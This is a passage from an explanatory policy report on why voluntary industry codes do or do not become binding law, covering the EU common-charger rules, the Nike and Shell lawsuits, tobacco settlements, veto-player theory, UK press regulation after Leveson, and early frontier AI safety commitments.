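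The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) credits the memorandum with cutting the number of charging solutions from 30 to three and attracting almost worldwide alignment. In an internal note, the European Commission (2021) counted only two remaining solutions, apparently because it grouped micro-USB with its successor, USB-C.

Apple was the main exception, using its proprietary Lightning connector from 2012. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that about 20 per cent of smartphones still had proprietary connectors and 39 per cent of all mobile phones used micro-USB. Few companies sold phones without a charger, so unwanted chargers continued to pile up in people's homes.

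The memorandum expired in 2014 after two extensions, and the Commission tried to negotiate another. Its threat to legislate was fairly weak because a 2014 directive on radio equipment let it adopt rules on compatibility with common chargers but did not explicitly let it impose a single connector. In March 2018 the industry offered a new memorandum based on USB-C that still let companies use their own connectors at the phone's end of the cable. The Commission rejected this as inadequate, and some members of the European Parliament complained that strong firms could veto any voluntary solution.

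The Commission ordered three studies. The first found that the 2009 memorandum had worked but had not produced full compatibility, partly because chargers with the same plug could still deliver different speeds. The second found that wireless charging was too new for compulsory rules. The third found that selling phones without chargers would reduce waste but be somewhat less convenient for buyers. In the Commission's public consultation, 63 per cent of the citizens who took part wanted the EU to require a standard charger and 31 per cent preferred an industry agreement. People annoyed by chargers were probably more likely to respond.

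The expected benefits of a law were modest. In a press release, the European Commission (2021) predicted that consumers would save about €250 million a year, roughly a tenth of the €2.4 billion they spent on separate chargers. Electronic waste would fall by 980 tonnes a year, compared with the roughly 11,000 tonnes that phone chargers produced in 2018. Most of the environmental gain would come from selling devices without chargers, which some manufacturers had already begun to do.

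The EU legislated anyway because a voluntary code was unlikely to close the remaining gap. Apple had little reason to give up its connector, and the 2009 text had allowed it to keep one. The Commission expected micro-USB to disappear by about 2024, but it expected proprietary connectors to still have 22 per cent of the market in 2030. It also feared that inaction would encourage other firms to introduce their own connectors. Since 2009, its aims had grown to include tablets, cameras and fast charging.

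Conflicting national laws played a smaller part. The Commission argued that member states might adopt different rules, but it did not refer to existing ones. It had a legal reason to make this argument, since it was using the EU's power to harmonise the internal market. Manufacturers had little reason to ask for the law, because the Commission expected it to reduce their annual turnover by €352 million. It expected retailers to gain €457 million.

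The Parliament approved the directive on 4 October 2022 by 602 votes to 13, with eight abstentions, as Agence Europe reported. It required phones, tablets and several other devices to have a USB-C port from December 2024, and laptops from April 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2022), the European standards bodies, welcomed the law's use of two of their technical standards. The directive took its precise terms from voluntary standards and added a legal duty to comply, enforced by national authorities.

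Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, more than a year before the European deadline. A separate iPhone for Europe would have been possible but expensive, so Apple followed the European rule even in countries that had passed no such law.

The charger code became law without a disaster or documented noncompliance. The original memorandum failed because it allowed Apple to keep its own connector, and a survey of signatories might still have found full compliance.

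### Does competition push rules up or down?

Competition between governments can also weaken rules. An American company can incorporate in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for incorporation fees by relaxing their company law. Delaware won, and scholars call such competition the Delaware effect. If governments fear that firms will leave, they may keep a code voluntary or weaken an existing law, as Germany's government proposed to do with its supply chain act.

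Vogel and Kagan discuss a subtler form, which they call political drag. A government that fears losing competitiveness may refuse to adopt rules its citizens want, even if the fear is unfounded. Drag is hard to detect because nothing visible happens when a code that would have become law in a closed economy stays voluntary.

The best comparative evidence concerns environmental law. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, followed 17 standards in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 were toward stricter standards and 53 toward looser ones, though 16 of the 53 merely reflected a new method of testing car exhausts.

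These figures rule out a general race to the bottom in the standards studied, but they do not show that trade pushed rules up. Holzinger and Sommerer counted a country's first standard as an upward change, however weak, and many countries had few environmental rules in 1970. Voters may have wanted cleaner air regardless of trade. Political drag could also have slowed the rise without reversing it.

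A related article, *What Drives the Upward Spiral in Environmental Policy?*, covers the same period and number of countries. It finds no effect of economic competition but clear effects of international harmonisation. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that both firms and governments prefer harmonisation to competition. A common standard protects firms from being undercut, much as a cartel would, and lets governments blame an international body if voters or industry dislike the result.

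The direction of change differs by subject. Holzinger and Sommerer cite several studies in which competition drove down taxes on capital, which can move abroad more easily than consumers. For labour rights, it seems to matter where exports go. The Monkey Cage's *More on Trade and Labor Rights* (2012) summarises research by Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash, who found that developing countries' labour rights improved as they exported more to countries with higher labour standards. Openness to trade alone did not have the same effect.

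## Lawsuits

A court can give a voluntary code legal force without a legislative vote. It can penalise a company for false claims about its conduct, or use a code to decide what a general legal duty requires. The risk of losing in court may persuade firms to accept a statute that limits their liability. But business groups have also used lawsuits to stop disclosure rules from becoming binding.

### Statements that have to be true

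The people a code is meant to protect are seldom parties to it, which makes it hard for them to sue a company for breaking its promise. Walmart's contracts with its foreign suppliers, for example, contained labour standards and allowed Walmart to inspect factories. When the suppliers' workers sued, a US federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009) because Walmart had reserved a right to inspect but had never promised the workers that it would.

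Consumer law avoids this difficulty because it forbids companies to mislead the public whether or not anyone has a contract. Nike bought most of its products from subcontractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia, and in 1993 it took responsibility for their compliance with local rules on pay, overtime and safety. Starting in October 1996, news reports alleged that workers earned less than the minimum wage and faced abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents that the workers earned, on average, double the local minimum wage and that factories obeyed local safety laws.

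Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, alleging that such statements were false. California then let any person bring such cases on behalf of the public, and Kasky had to show only that people were likely to be deceived. Two courts dismissed the suit because they thought Nike's statements were part of a public debate, and the US Constitution strongly protects that kind of speech. The California Supreme Court, in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), disagreed by four votes to three. The majority classed the statements as commercial speech because a company had made factual claims about its own operations to potential customers to promote sales. The Constitution does not protect commercial speech that is false or misleading.

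No court decided whether Nike had told the truth. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without a ruling, and the two sides settled that September. Nike admitted no liability and agreed to spend $1.5 million on factory monitoring and programmes for workers (Nike, 2003).

The California ruling made only part of Nike's commitment legally binding. Nike had to tell the truth about its factories but did not have to improve them, and a company that says nothing has no such obligation. The ruling is also easier to apply to statements about the present than to statements about the future. "Our workers earn double the minimum wage" is either true or false today, but "we aim to pay a living wage by 2030" is hard to prove false unless the company never meant it.

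### Soft law and the duty of care

Dutch law makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper social conduct, and judges must work out what those standards require. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, joined with other campaign groups and more than 17,000 individuals to sue Shell under this rule.

In *Vereniging Milieudefensie v Royal Dutch Shell PLC* (2021), the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. According to Clifford Chance's *Climate Change, Human Rights and Corporate Duties* (2021), no court had given a company such an order before. The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations (Scope 1), from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and from its suppliers and customers (Scope 3). Scope 3 makes up about 95 per cent of the total.

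The judges first based the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life, which dangerous climate change threatens. Those rights mainly bind governments, so the judges used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the non-binding standard behind Germany's action plan, to show that companies have their own responsibility. Shell had endorsed the principles. The judges took the 45 per cent figure from climate science on the worldwide emissions cut needed by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C.

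The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) upheld Shell's duty to limit its emissions but rejected the 45 per cent figure. It held that companies like Shell have this duty even if no statute imposes it, that soft law helps to define it, and that new EU climate laws had not replaced it. But 45 per cent was a global average, and the judges could not derive Shell's share from it. If Shell sold gas to a customer that used to burn coal, for example, its own emissions would rise while the world's might fall.

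The judges also looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. Even in the claimants' recalculation, the experts' estimates of the necessary cuts ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 per cent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 per cent for gas. The court declined to use an International Energy Agency forecast instead, because the agency had never intended it as a binding standard for one company.

Shell therefore has a legal duty of uncertain size, much like states' duty to take "appropriate measures" under the Vienna Convention. Governments later negotiated numerical limits on CFCs, but a court needs a source for any number it imposes. *Business and human rights implications of climate change litigation*, an article on the 2021 judgment, argued that domestic lawsuits can help harden international soft law. The appeal supports the view that lawsuits can help make soft law obligatory, but suggests that judges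 will struggle to add precision that the soft law lacks.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal in its case against Shell in May 2026, and a judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New lawsuit against Shell* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie has also filed a second suit, over Shell's plans to produce more gas without cutting oil production. In the first case, the Court of Appeal remarked that investing in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty, but it did not have to decide the point. A court could rule on new fields without setting a percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions.

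### Accepting regulation in return for protection

Firms that expect to lose in court may prefer a statute, provided it removes enough of the risk. American cigarette companies offered to accept one on those terms in 1997. In their voluntary code of 1964, they had promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21, and for decades they had defeated almost every suit by smokers. But in 1994 states began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers, which was a much larger threat.

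In June 1997 the tobacco companies reached a deal with the attorneys general of about 40 states. They would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation by the FDA, and stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. In return, they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct, as well as an annual cap on what they could owe. Only Congress could grant this, because the attorneys general had no power to cancel other people's claims.

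The Senate's version raised the payments to more than $500 billion and gave the companies much less protection from liability. They withdrew their support in April 1998 and campaigned against the bill, which failed that June. They had been willing to accept strict rules in exchange for limits on their liability, but this bill left most of that liability in place.

The lawsuits still produced binding rules. In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted many of the advertising limits as court-enforceable terms. The settlement forbids them to target people under 18, so the promise not to target young people became binding but covered fewer of them than the 1964 code. Smaller manufacturers that had not signed could have undercut those that had, so all 46 states passed statutes requiring non-signers to set money aside for future claims.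 Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, and the act did not include the protection from lawsuits that the companies had sought. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the act, while its main rivals opposed it.

Vaccine makers had more to bargain with than cigarette makers, because legislators had reason to fear a shortage of vaccines but not of cigarettes. The US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that lawsuits over a combined vaccine against whooping cough and other diseases had driven two of its three American manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund and restricted suits against manufacturers, but required them to keep safety records for each batch.

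### Do lawsuits make pledges vaguer?

If a pledge can lead to a lawsuit, a firm may write a vaguer one or none at all. Suppose a precise pledge is worth 10 to a firm in goodwill, a vague one is worth 6, and breaking the precise one leads to a lawsuit costing 30. A firm with a 5 per cent chance of failure expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8.5 from the precise pledge, so it still chooses that one. A firm with a 20 per cent chance expects to gain only 4 and chooses the vague one. Firms switch to the vague pledge when their chance of failure exceeds about 13 per cent.

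In this example, liability discourages precise pledges only from the firms most likely to break them, which makes the remaining precise pledges more believable. The result is worse if reliable firms also face lawsuits. If any precise pledge carries expected legal costs of 5, whether or not the firm keeps it, the reliable firm's gain falls to 3.5 and it also chooses the vague pledge.

Nike's behaviour after the California ruling is the best-known evidence that firms respond this way. The company withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002 because of the state's law, and then its report for 2003. 3BL Media's *Nike report bites the dust despite Kasky settlement* notes that some commentators thought Nike had overreacted. In April 2005 Nike ended what Murray (2005), in *Nike makes the step to transparency*, called a three-year silence. According to Nike (2005), it also became the first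 company in its industry to name its contract factories, more than 700 of them.

In November 2004 California's voters restricted these suits to people who had themselves lost money or property. Kasky had sued on behalf of the general public, so the change reduced Nike's legal risk. Nike, which had stopped reporting when that risk rose, started again five months after the vote. The timing is consistent with liability having affected Nike's reporting, though the company may have had other reasons to publish.

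A similar retreat in Canada followed the legal change more closely. In June 2024, as Parliament passed a law requiring companies to substantiate their environmental claims, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, removed nearly all the content from its website, citing uncertainty about the new law. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the deleted material was false and how much was true but expensive to prove.

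Shell's record is harder to interpret. In 2024, while its appeal was pending, the company abandoned a target to cut the carbon intensity of its energy products by 45 per cent by 2035, and loosened its 2030 target from 20 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent. It cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. The lawsuit may also have been a motive, but the timing alone does not show that it was.

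Shell's targets both helped and hurt it in court. It had promised to cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by the equivalent of 48 per cent from 2019 levels, more than the claimants wanted, and had already achieved much of that cut. The Hague Court of Appeal therefore saw no sign that Shell would breach its duty on these emissions. But when Shell argued that it had no influence over its customers' emissions, the judges pointed out that it had set targets for those emissions. A precise target can thus protect a company that is on course to meet it, which gives some companies a reason to keep their targets.

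Evidence that firms choose vaguer wording is weaker than evidence that they choose silence. American courts do reward vague wording. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated its ethics code, partly because such a code is "inherently aspirational". To show that lawyers draft pledges with such rulings in mind, researchers would need to compare the wording before and after a change in liability, preferably alongside the wording of similar firms in places where the law stayed the same.

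### Lawsuits that block new rules

Companies can also go to court to keep disclosure voluntary. In 2023 California passed one law requiring companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions, and another requiring those above $500 million to report their financial risks from climate change. According to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the state argued that the laws would help standardise disclosures many firms were already making.

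Business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the state was violating the constitutional right to free speech by forcing companies to speak on controversial questions. A district court refused to suspend the laws, but in November 2025 an appeals court suspended the financial risk law, six weeks before the first reports were due. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the same court's fuller ruling a year later. The judges let California require Scope 1 and 2 reports, which were due the next day, but found that the Scope 3 requirement and the financial risk law probably violated the Constitution. The ruling is preliminary, but both requirements remain suspended. The AI company xAI has challenged another Californian disclosure law, on training data, but has not yet obtained an injunction.

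Together with the Nike case, this ruling gives American companies a reason to stay silent. A company that voluntarily publishes figures for its customers' emissions may be sued if they are misleading, but courts currently prevent California from requiring it to publish any.

A new rule can also fail because the agency that wrote it lacked the authority to issue it. In 1996 the FDA restricted the marketing of cigarettes to minors, and tobacco companies sued. The US Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four in 2000, because Congress had never given it power over tobacco. Congress granted that power in 2009 and told the agency to reissue the rule, which took effect in 2010.

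## Veto points and other conditions that keep codes voluntary

Laws can take years to pass, as the one giving the FDA power over tobacco did, or never pass, because several people or bodies have to agree to them. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called these people and bodies veto players and used the concept to compare how easily different countries can change their policies. A veto point is a stage at which a veto player can block a law.

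A constitution creates some veto players. In the United States, for example, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to a law, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president. Other veto players are parties that a coalition government needs for its majority, because any one of them can stop a bill. Change becomes harder as veto players grow in number, move further apart in their views, and become more united internally.

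### The most reluctant player

Suppose the current law is at 0 on a scale of strictness, and three veto players would ideally like laws at 2, 4 and 9. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, assumes that each player prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The player at 2 is equally far from 0 and 4, so it accepts only laws below 4. The limits for the other two players are also twice their ideal points, at 8 and 18. All three must agree to change the law, so nothing stricter than 4 can pass.

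If a fourth player wants a law at 0.5, the ceiling falls to 1. But a fourth player at 3 changes nothing, because it accepts any law that the players at 2 and 9 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Simply counting veto players can mislead, because an extra one matters only if its views differ enough from the others'.

Within the possible range, the outcome depends on who writes the proposal. With players at 2, 4 and 9, the player at 2 would propose exactly 2, while either of the others would propose a law just below 4. Once the player at 0.5 joins, proposals would range only from 0.5 to just below 1. A determined minister who controls the text of a bill can therefore achieve little if one veto player is very reluctant.

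A trigger such as a scandal works by moving the players' ideal points. The table shows four possibilities.

| Situation | Ideal points | Ceiling on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 0.5, 2, 4, 9 | 1 |
| Scandal moves everyone except the most reluctant player | 0.5, 5, 8, 12 | 1 |
| Scandal moves only the most reluctant player | 3, 2, 4, 9 | 4 |
| Scandal moves everyone | 3, 5, 8, 12 | 6 |

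In the second row, three of the four players want much stricter rules than before, but the ceiling stays the same. Opinion polls and speeches would show a great change in mood, and an observer might expect a law to follow. In the third row, the ceiling quadruples when one player changes position.

Documented noncompliance can make a stricter law possible without changing anyone's ideal point. Tsebelis's theory concerns the legal status quo, but legislators may also compare a bill with what firms already do. Suppose the players' ideal points are 2, 4 and 9, and a voluntary code has raised firms' conduct from 0 to 1. The player at 2 will now accept a law only if it is below 3. If the code raises conduct to 2, that player will block any stricter law. If a survey then shows that firms are ignoring the code, the practical status quo is back at 0 and laws of up to 4 are possible again.

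The theory predicts which laws can pass, but not whether anyone will propose one. It is also hard to test on a single law, because researchers seldom know the players' ideal points before a vote and can explain almost any result if they infer those points afterwards. Because real bills cover more than one subject, a player that dislikes strict rules may accept them in exchange for something else, as American food manufacturers did when they supported compulsory labelling in return for a uniform national law.

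Veto players also protect a law once it has passed, since repealing it needs their agreement too. Tsebelis takes no general view on whether this stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the current rules.

### Threats and promises

Veto points have two opposite effects on voluntary codes. They make a government's threat to legislate less credible, so firms have less reason to sign. But they also make its promise not to legislate more credible, which should reassure firms that do sign. Economists have mostly emphasised the reassurance. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, cites research by Witold Henisz, who found more investment and faster growth where governments could not easily change the economic rules.

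Suppose a law would cost an industry 100, and money spent on a code is wasted if the law passes anyway. Firms will spend at most 100 times the amount by which complying with the code, rather than refusing to sign it, reduces the chance of a law. The figures in the table are invented.

| Government | Chance of law if firms refuse | Chance of law if firms comply | Most that firms will spend on a code |
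|---|---|---|---|
| Can legislate easily and may break its promise | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Can legislate easily but has tied itself to its promise | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| Faces many veto points | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Faces many veto points, while courts and states can act without it | 20% | 15% | 5 |

Veto points lower both chances. In the third row, firms can be almost certain that the government will keep its promise, but the promise is worth little because a law was unlikely anyway. A government is best able to obtain a demanding code if it can legislate easily but can also convincingly bind itself to its promise.

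### Pollution agreements in four countries

*Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) examined these effects in agreements where firms and regulators bargain over targets for cutting pollution. Some of these agreements replace regulation, while others offer firms more flexibility under existing rules if they cut pollution further than the law requires.

The Netherlands had more than 100 voluntary environmental agreements. Germany had about 90, most of them negotiated with whole industries to replace or pre-empt regulation, and France had about 20. The United States had about 40 voluntary programmes, but only one major negotiated agreement, Project XL, and none that replaced regulation for an entire industry.

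Delmas and Terlaak argue that American regulators could not make credible threats or promises. Different parties often controlled the presidency and Congress, so industry had little reason to expect a new statute. Under Project XL, firms accepted stricter limits for a particular site and could choose how to meet them. But Congress had never clearly authorised the EPA to relax its rules, and citizens could sue if the agency did so. To avoid lawsuits, the EPA brought outside groups into the negotiations, which could then take so long that the costs to firms outweighed the benefits.

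American fragmentation did not protect the EPA's promises, because they were promises to relax existing rules. Keeping such a promise requires the regulator to act, and courts, states and Congress can all obstruct that action. The economists' argument applies to promises not to pass a new statute, which are safe if nobody can pass one.

German ministers could usually rely on a majority in parliament, and citizens had fewer rights to challenge agreements in court. In 1995 German industry promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. But a new government, which could also legislate easily, began taxing electricity in 1999, although it gave manufacturers a large discount.

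The Dutch government bound itself more firmly. Parliament approved the agreements, and firms could choose whether to join. Once both sides had signed, the agreements had the status of private contracts that civil courts could enforce. In the chemical industry, companies submitted environmental plans every four years, and those with acceptable plans received more flexible permits. Environmental groups took part in the process and increasingly monitored the results, so they had less reason to sue.

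France used agreements that were not legally binding as pilot projects for later regulation. Carmakers, for example, agreed with two ministries on targets for reducing waste from scrapped vehicles, and officials expected to turn the lessons into ordinary rules. A lack of veto points makes a code easy to negotiate, but it can also make the code easy to replace with binding rules.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Delmas and Terlaak rate the potential for agreements as high in France and medium in Germany, but Germany had far more of them. They also write that one coalition controls both houses of the German parliament, whereas Tsebelis notes that different majorities had controlled the two houses for much of the previous twenty years. German threats may therefore have been weaker than they appear in the study. The United States also had a more adversarial business culture and weaker trade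 associations than the other three countries, so four cases cannot isolate the effect of veto points. Finally, the study explains where agreements arise, not how long they stay voluntary.

### American and European self-regulation

Newman and Bach (2004) found a similar contrast in the rules for online content and personal data. They attribute it to the tools governments use to make firms act together. They call American self-regulation legalistic and European self-regulation coordinated.

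In a briefing in *The New Economy*, Bach (2007) describes the American government as a latent "rule-maker of last resort" that leaves firms to write their own rules and intervenes if they fail. European governments act more like partners. They help set up industry associations, agree goals with them and may give their rules legal force.

The EU passed a general privacy law, and industry associations then drafted codes for their sectors in consultation with regulators. The United States had privacy statutes for some sectors and relied on private certification schemes for the rest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, could act against a company that broke its published privacy policy.

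Attempts to regulate online content show how a court can become a veto player. The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 to restrict indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions the following year. When Bach wrote, neither of the two later laws on children's access to harmful material had fully survived in the courts. Companies such as IBM, AOL and Microsoft supported voluntary systems for rating websites instead, and each internet provider largely decided how to protect its users. In Europe, the Commission helped finance associations that ran hotlines and developed content ratings.

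Bach considers the American threat credible, while Delmas and Terlaak consider it weak. They may disagree partly because they have different threats in mind. A deadlocked Congress is unlikely to pass a new statute, but the FTC or a private claimant can still sue under an existing one. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to become more active where legislators cannot agree. Many veto points may therefore keep a code from being enacted as a statute while encouraging courts to give it legal force.

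### Opposition, divided ministries and lack of expertise

An industry that opposes a law can block or weaken it by persuading a single veto player. In the example with players at 2, 4 and 9, lobbyists who move the first player from 2 to 0.5 lower the ceiling on strictness from 4 to 1. Campaigners can restore the ceiling only by winning that player back, even if the other two support them. In Glachant's lobbying model, a single legislator decides, so an industry has to pay for every reduction in strictness. With several veto players, it can choose the cheapest one to influence.

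Strong trade associations also make codes easier to create. American paint manufacturers began negotiating with the EPA in 1994 over emissions of polluting solvents, but the talks failed because the manufacturers' businesses were too different for them to agree on a target. German associations could negotiate for a whole industry and persuade their members to accept the result. A well-organised industry is therefore better able to offer a code and to resist the law that might replace it.

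Divisions among ministries can stop a bill before it reaches the legislature. If a cabinet drafts bills by consensus, a minister who speaks for industry has an informal veto, as Germany's economics minister had over the survey of human rights practices. The US divides environmental policy among the EPA and four other departments. In the Netherlands, a single ministry had the main responsibility, and the cabinet approved its national plan. Cabinet approval adds an early veto point but makes later resistance from other ministries less likely.

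Governments also have reason to wait when they lack expertise. According to Bach, officials in Europe and America promoted self-regulation of the internet because the technology was complex and changing fast. Their early attempts to apply existing rules had gone badly. In Bavaria, for example, police raided the offices of CompuServe, an internet provider, and prosecutors charged its head over pornography that other people had posted.

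This condition should be temporary if officials use the code to learn, as the French ministries meant to do with scrapped vehicles. It can last much longer if the firms keep the information to themselves, because a regulator that never sees how a code works in practice cannot write a precise law or show that one is needed.

### A code that is just good enough

A modest code can prevent legislation by making it not worth campaigning for. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that first decides how much pollution to cut voluntarily. An environmental group then decides whether to pay for a political campaign, which leads to a bill that may or may not pass.

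The law would require a pollution cut of 0.5. The group values each unit of pollution cut at 1, so if the industry has already cut V and the bill has a probability p of passing, the group expects to gain p × (0.5 − V) from campaigning. The industry can prevent the campaign by making V large enough that this gain doesn't exceed the campaign's cost. A cut of V costs the industry V². If the industry does nothing and the group campaigns, the industry's expected cost is p × 0.25. In the table, a campaign costs the group 0.05.

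| Chance that a bill passes | Voluntary cut needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Adopt a weak code |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Risk a law |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Adopt a strict code |

At 5 per cent, the group would not campaign even if the industry did nothing. At 15 per cent, the industry can keep the issue off the agenda with a code that achieves only a third of what the law would require. At 50 per cent, the group demands so much that the industry prefers to risk legislation. A stronger threat can therefore lead to less voluntary action, whereas the usual theory predicts more.

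Veto points help keep codes voluntary by lowering the chance that a bill passes. In a country where laws seldom pass, a weak code may last for decades even if it satisfies no one, because people who want stricter rules don't expect to get them.

The code may no longer prevent a campaign if campaigning becomes cheaper. With a 15 per cent code, the group's expected gain from campaigning is 0.05, exactly what a campaign costs. If a scandal brings volunteers and free publicity, and the cost falls to 0.04, the group will campaign even though the firms have kept their promise. Firms that do not know how much a campaign would cost may protect themselves with a stricter code. Lyon and Maxwell suggest this could explain why some American companies cut greenhouse gases voluntarily when the government firmly opposed compulsory limits.

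### When states can act without the centre

Federalism adds veto points if state governments can block or obstruct national policy, but it also lets states pass their own laws. Each state has its own veto players, and in some states none of them will be very reluctant. If the national ceiling is 1 but a state's veto players are at 4 and 6, that state can pass a law of up to 8.

When many states can legislate, at least one is likely to do so. If each of 50 states had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a law in a given year, the chance that at least one would pass a law would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. States' decisions are not independent, because states copy one another and face the same lobbyists. Still, if states are free to act, deadlock in the national legislature is much weaker evidence that a code will stay voluntary. Some states acted on frontier AI while bills stalled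 in Congress.

Conflicting state laws can also lead firms to accept a national law, but firms lose this reason if the national legislature preempts state laws without replacing them. Preemption must also pass the national veto points, so a legislature too deadlocked to pass a national law may also be unable to preempt state laws.

### The British press after Leveson

Britain has few veto points, and Tsebelis classifies it as having a single veto player because one party normally controls both the government and the House of Commons. British newspapers nevertheless avoided a law that Parliament had already passed.

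In 2011 the *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, closed after a scandal over its journalists hacking the phones of celebrities and a murdered schoolgirl. The prime minister, David Cameron, ordered a two-part public inquiry led by Lord Justice Leveson. According to Antoniou, the first part examined the press's relationship with the public, police and politicians. The second was to investigate unlawful conduct inside media companies and journalists' dealings with the police.

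Leveson's 2012 report proposed that the press continue to regulate itself, with an independent body to check whether its regulators met certain standards. A 2013 royal charter, a formal instrument issued in the monarch's name, provided for that body, the Press Recognition Panel, which began work in November 2014.

Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 gave publishers a reason to join a regulator the panel had approved. As the UK Government's *S40 Assessment of Impacts* explains, a publisher outside the system could have to pay the costs of a legal claim against it whatever the outcome, while members would have protection. Suppose a newspaper spends £100,000 defending a libel claim, the claimant spends £150,000, and the newspaper wins. The claimant would normally pay most of both bills. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined an approved regulator could owe the full £250,000,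 unless the judge made an exception.

The provision never took effect. The panel approved one regulator, IMPRESS, but no major publication joined it, according to Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*. Most large publishers had joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry set up in 2014 and which never sought approval. In March 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would not bring section 40 into force and would cancel the second part of the inquiry. The Law Gazette reported that he cited "seismic changes" in the media since 2011. Parliament repealed the section in the Media Act 2024, which became law on 24 May, the last day before Parliament closed for a general election.

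The number of veto players cannot explain why section 40 did not take effect. Parliament passed it in 2013 under a two-party coalition. The single-party government elected in 2015 could have brought it into force more easily, but chose not to.

How the act came into force explains more. Whitmey (2018) points out in *Leveson Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act* that sections 34 to 39 were set to start automatically one year after the recognition panel was established. These sections, which mainly concern extra damages against publishers outside the system, took effect in November 2015. Section 40 needed a further order from a minister. The same Parliament passed both sets of rules after the same scandal, but only section 40 depended on a later government's willingness to act. The comparison is imperfect, because publishers feared section 40 more and would have fought harder to stop it whatever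 its start date.

Their opposition was well organised. The News Media Association's *Media Bill Report Stage Third Reading Briefing Repeal of Section 40* (2024) argued that Leveson had wanted regulation to remain voluntary and that the press had since reformed itself. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, told the House of Lords that Section 40 held "a gun to the head" of the free press. Politicians also had an unusual reason to listen to this industry, because it influences how voters see them.

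Besides commercial interests, the opponents of section 40 included the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press freedom group, which joined nine other organisations in urging repeal (CPJ, 2024). The evidence for one of the government's main arguments, that section 40 could ruin publishers, was hard for outsiders to check. Inforrm (2024), a blog on media law, describes a freedom of information request for that evidence. The ministry refused the request, the information regulator ordered disclosure, and the answer arrived in November 2024, six months after the repeal.

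Several other conditions fit the case poorly. Leveson had supplied a detailed design, so lack of expertise was not the obstacle, and the decision did not depend on an open dispute between ministries. IPSO may have helped keep the code voluntary by giving ministers an alternative to point to, though it did not satisfy many victims of press intrusion.

The best explanation is that the measure faced organised opposition and a single government could stop it by doing nothing. The scandal had led the veto players to pass the act in 2013, but their support did not last until a minister had to sign the order.

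## Which frontier AI commitments have become law

Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have made safety commitments that no law required. A frontier AI code is any such commitment, whether a joint pledge, a company's own safety framework or an official code of practice. California, New York and Illinois have written some of these commitments into law, and the EU has linked a voluntary code to a binding regulation.

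### The voluntary codes

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

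At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries went further and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would set its own thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit.

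None of these codes gave anyone a legal claim if a company broke its word, and none appointed an outside body to check.

### California's two bills

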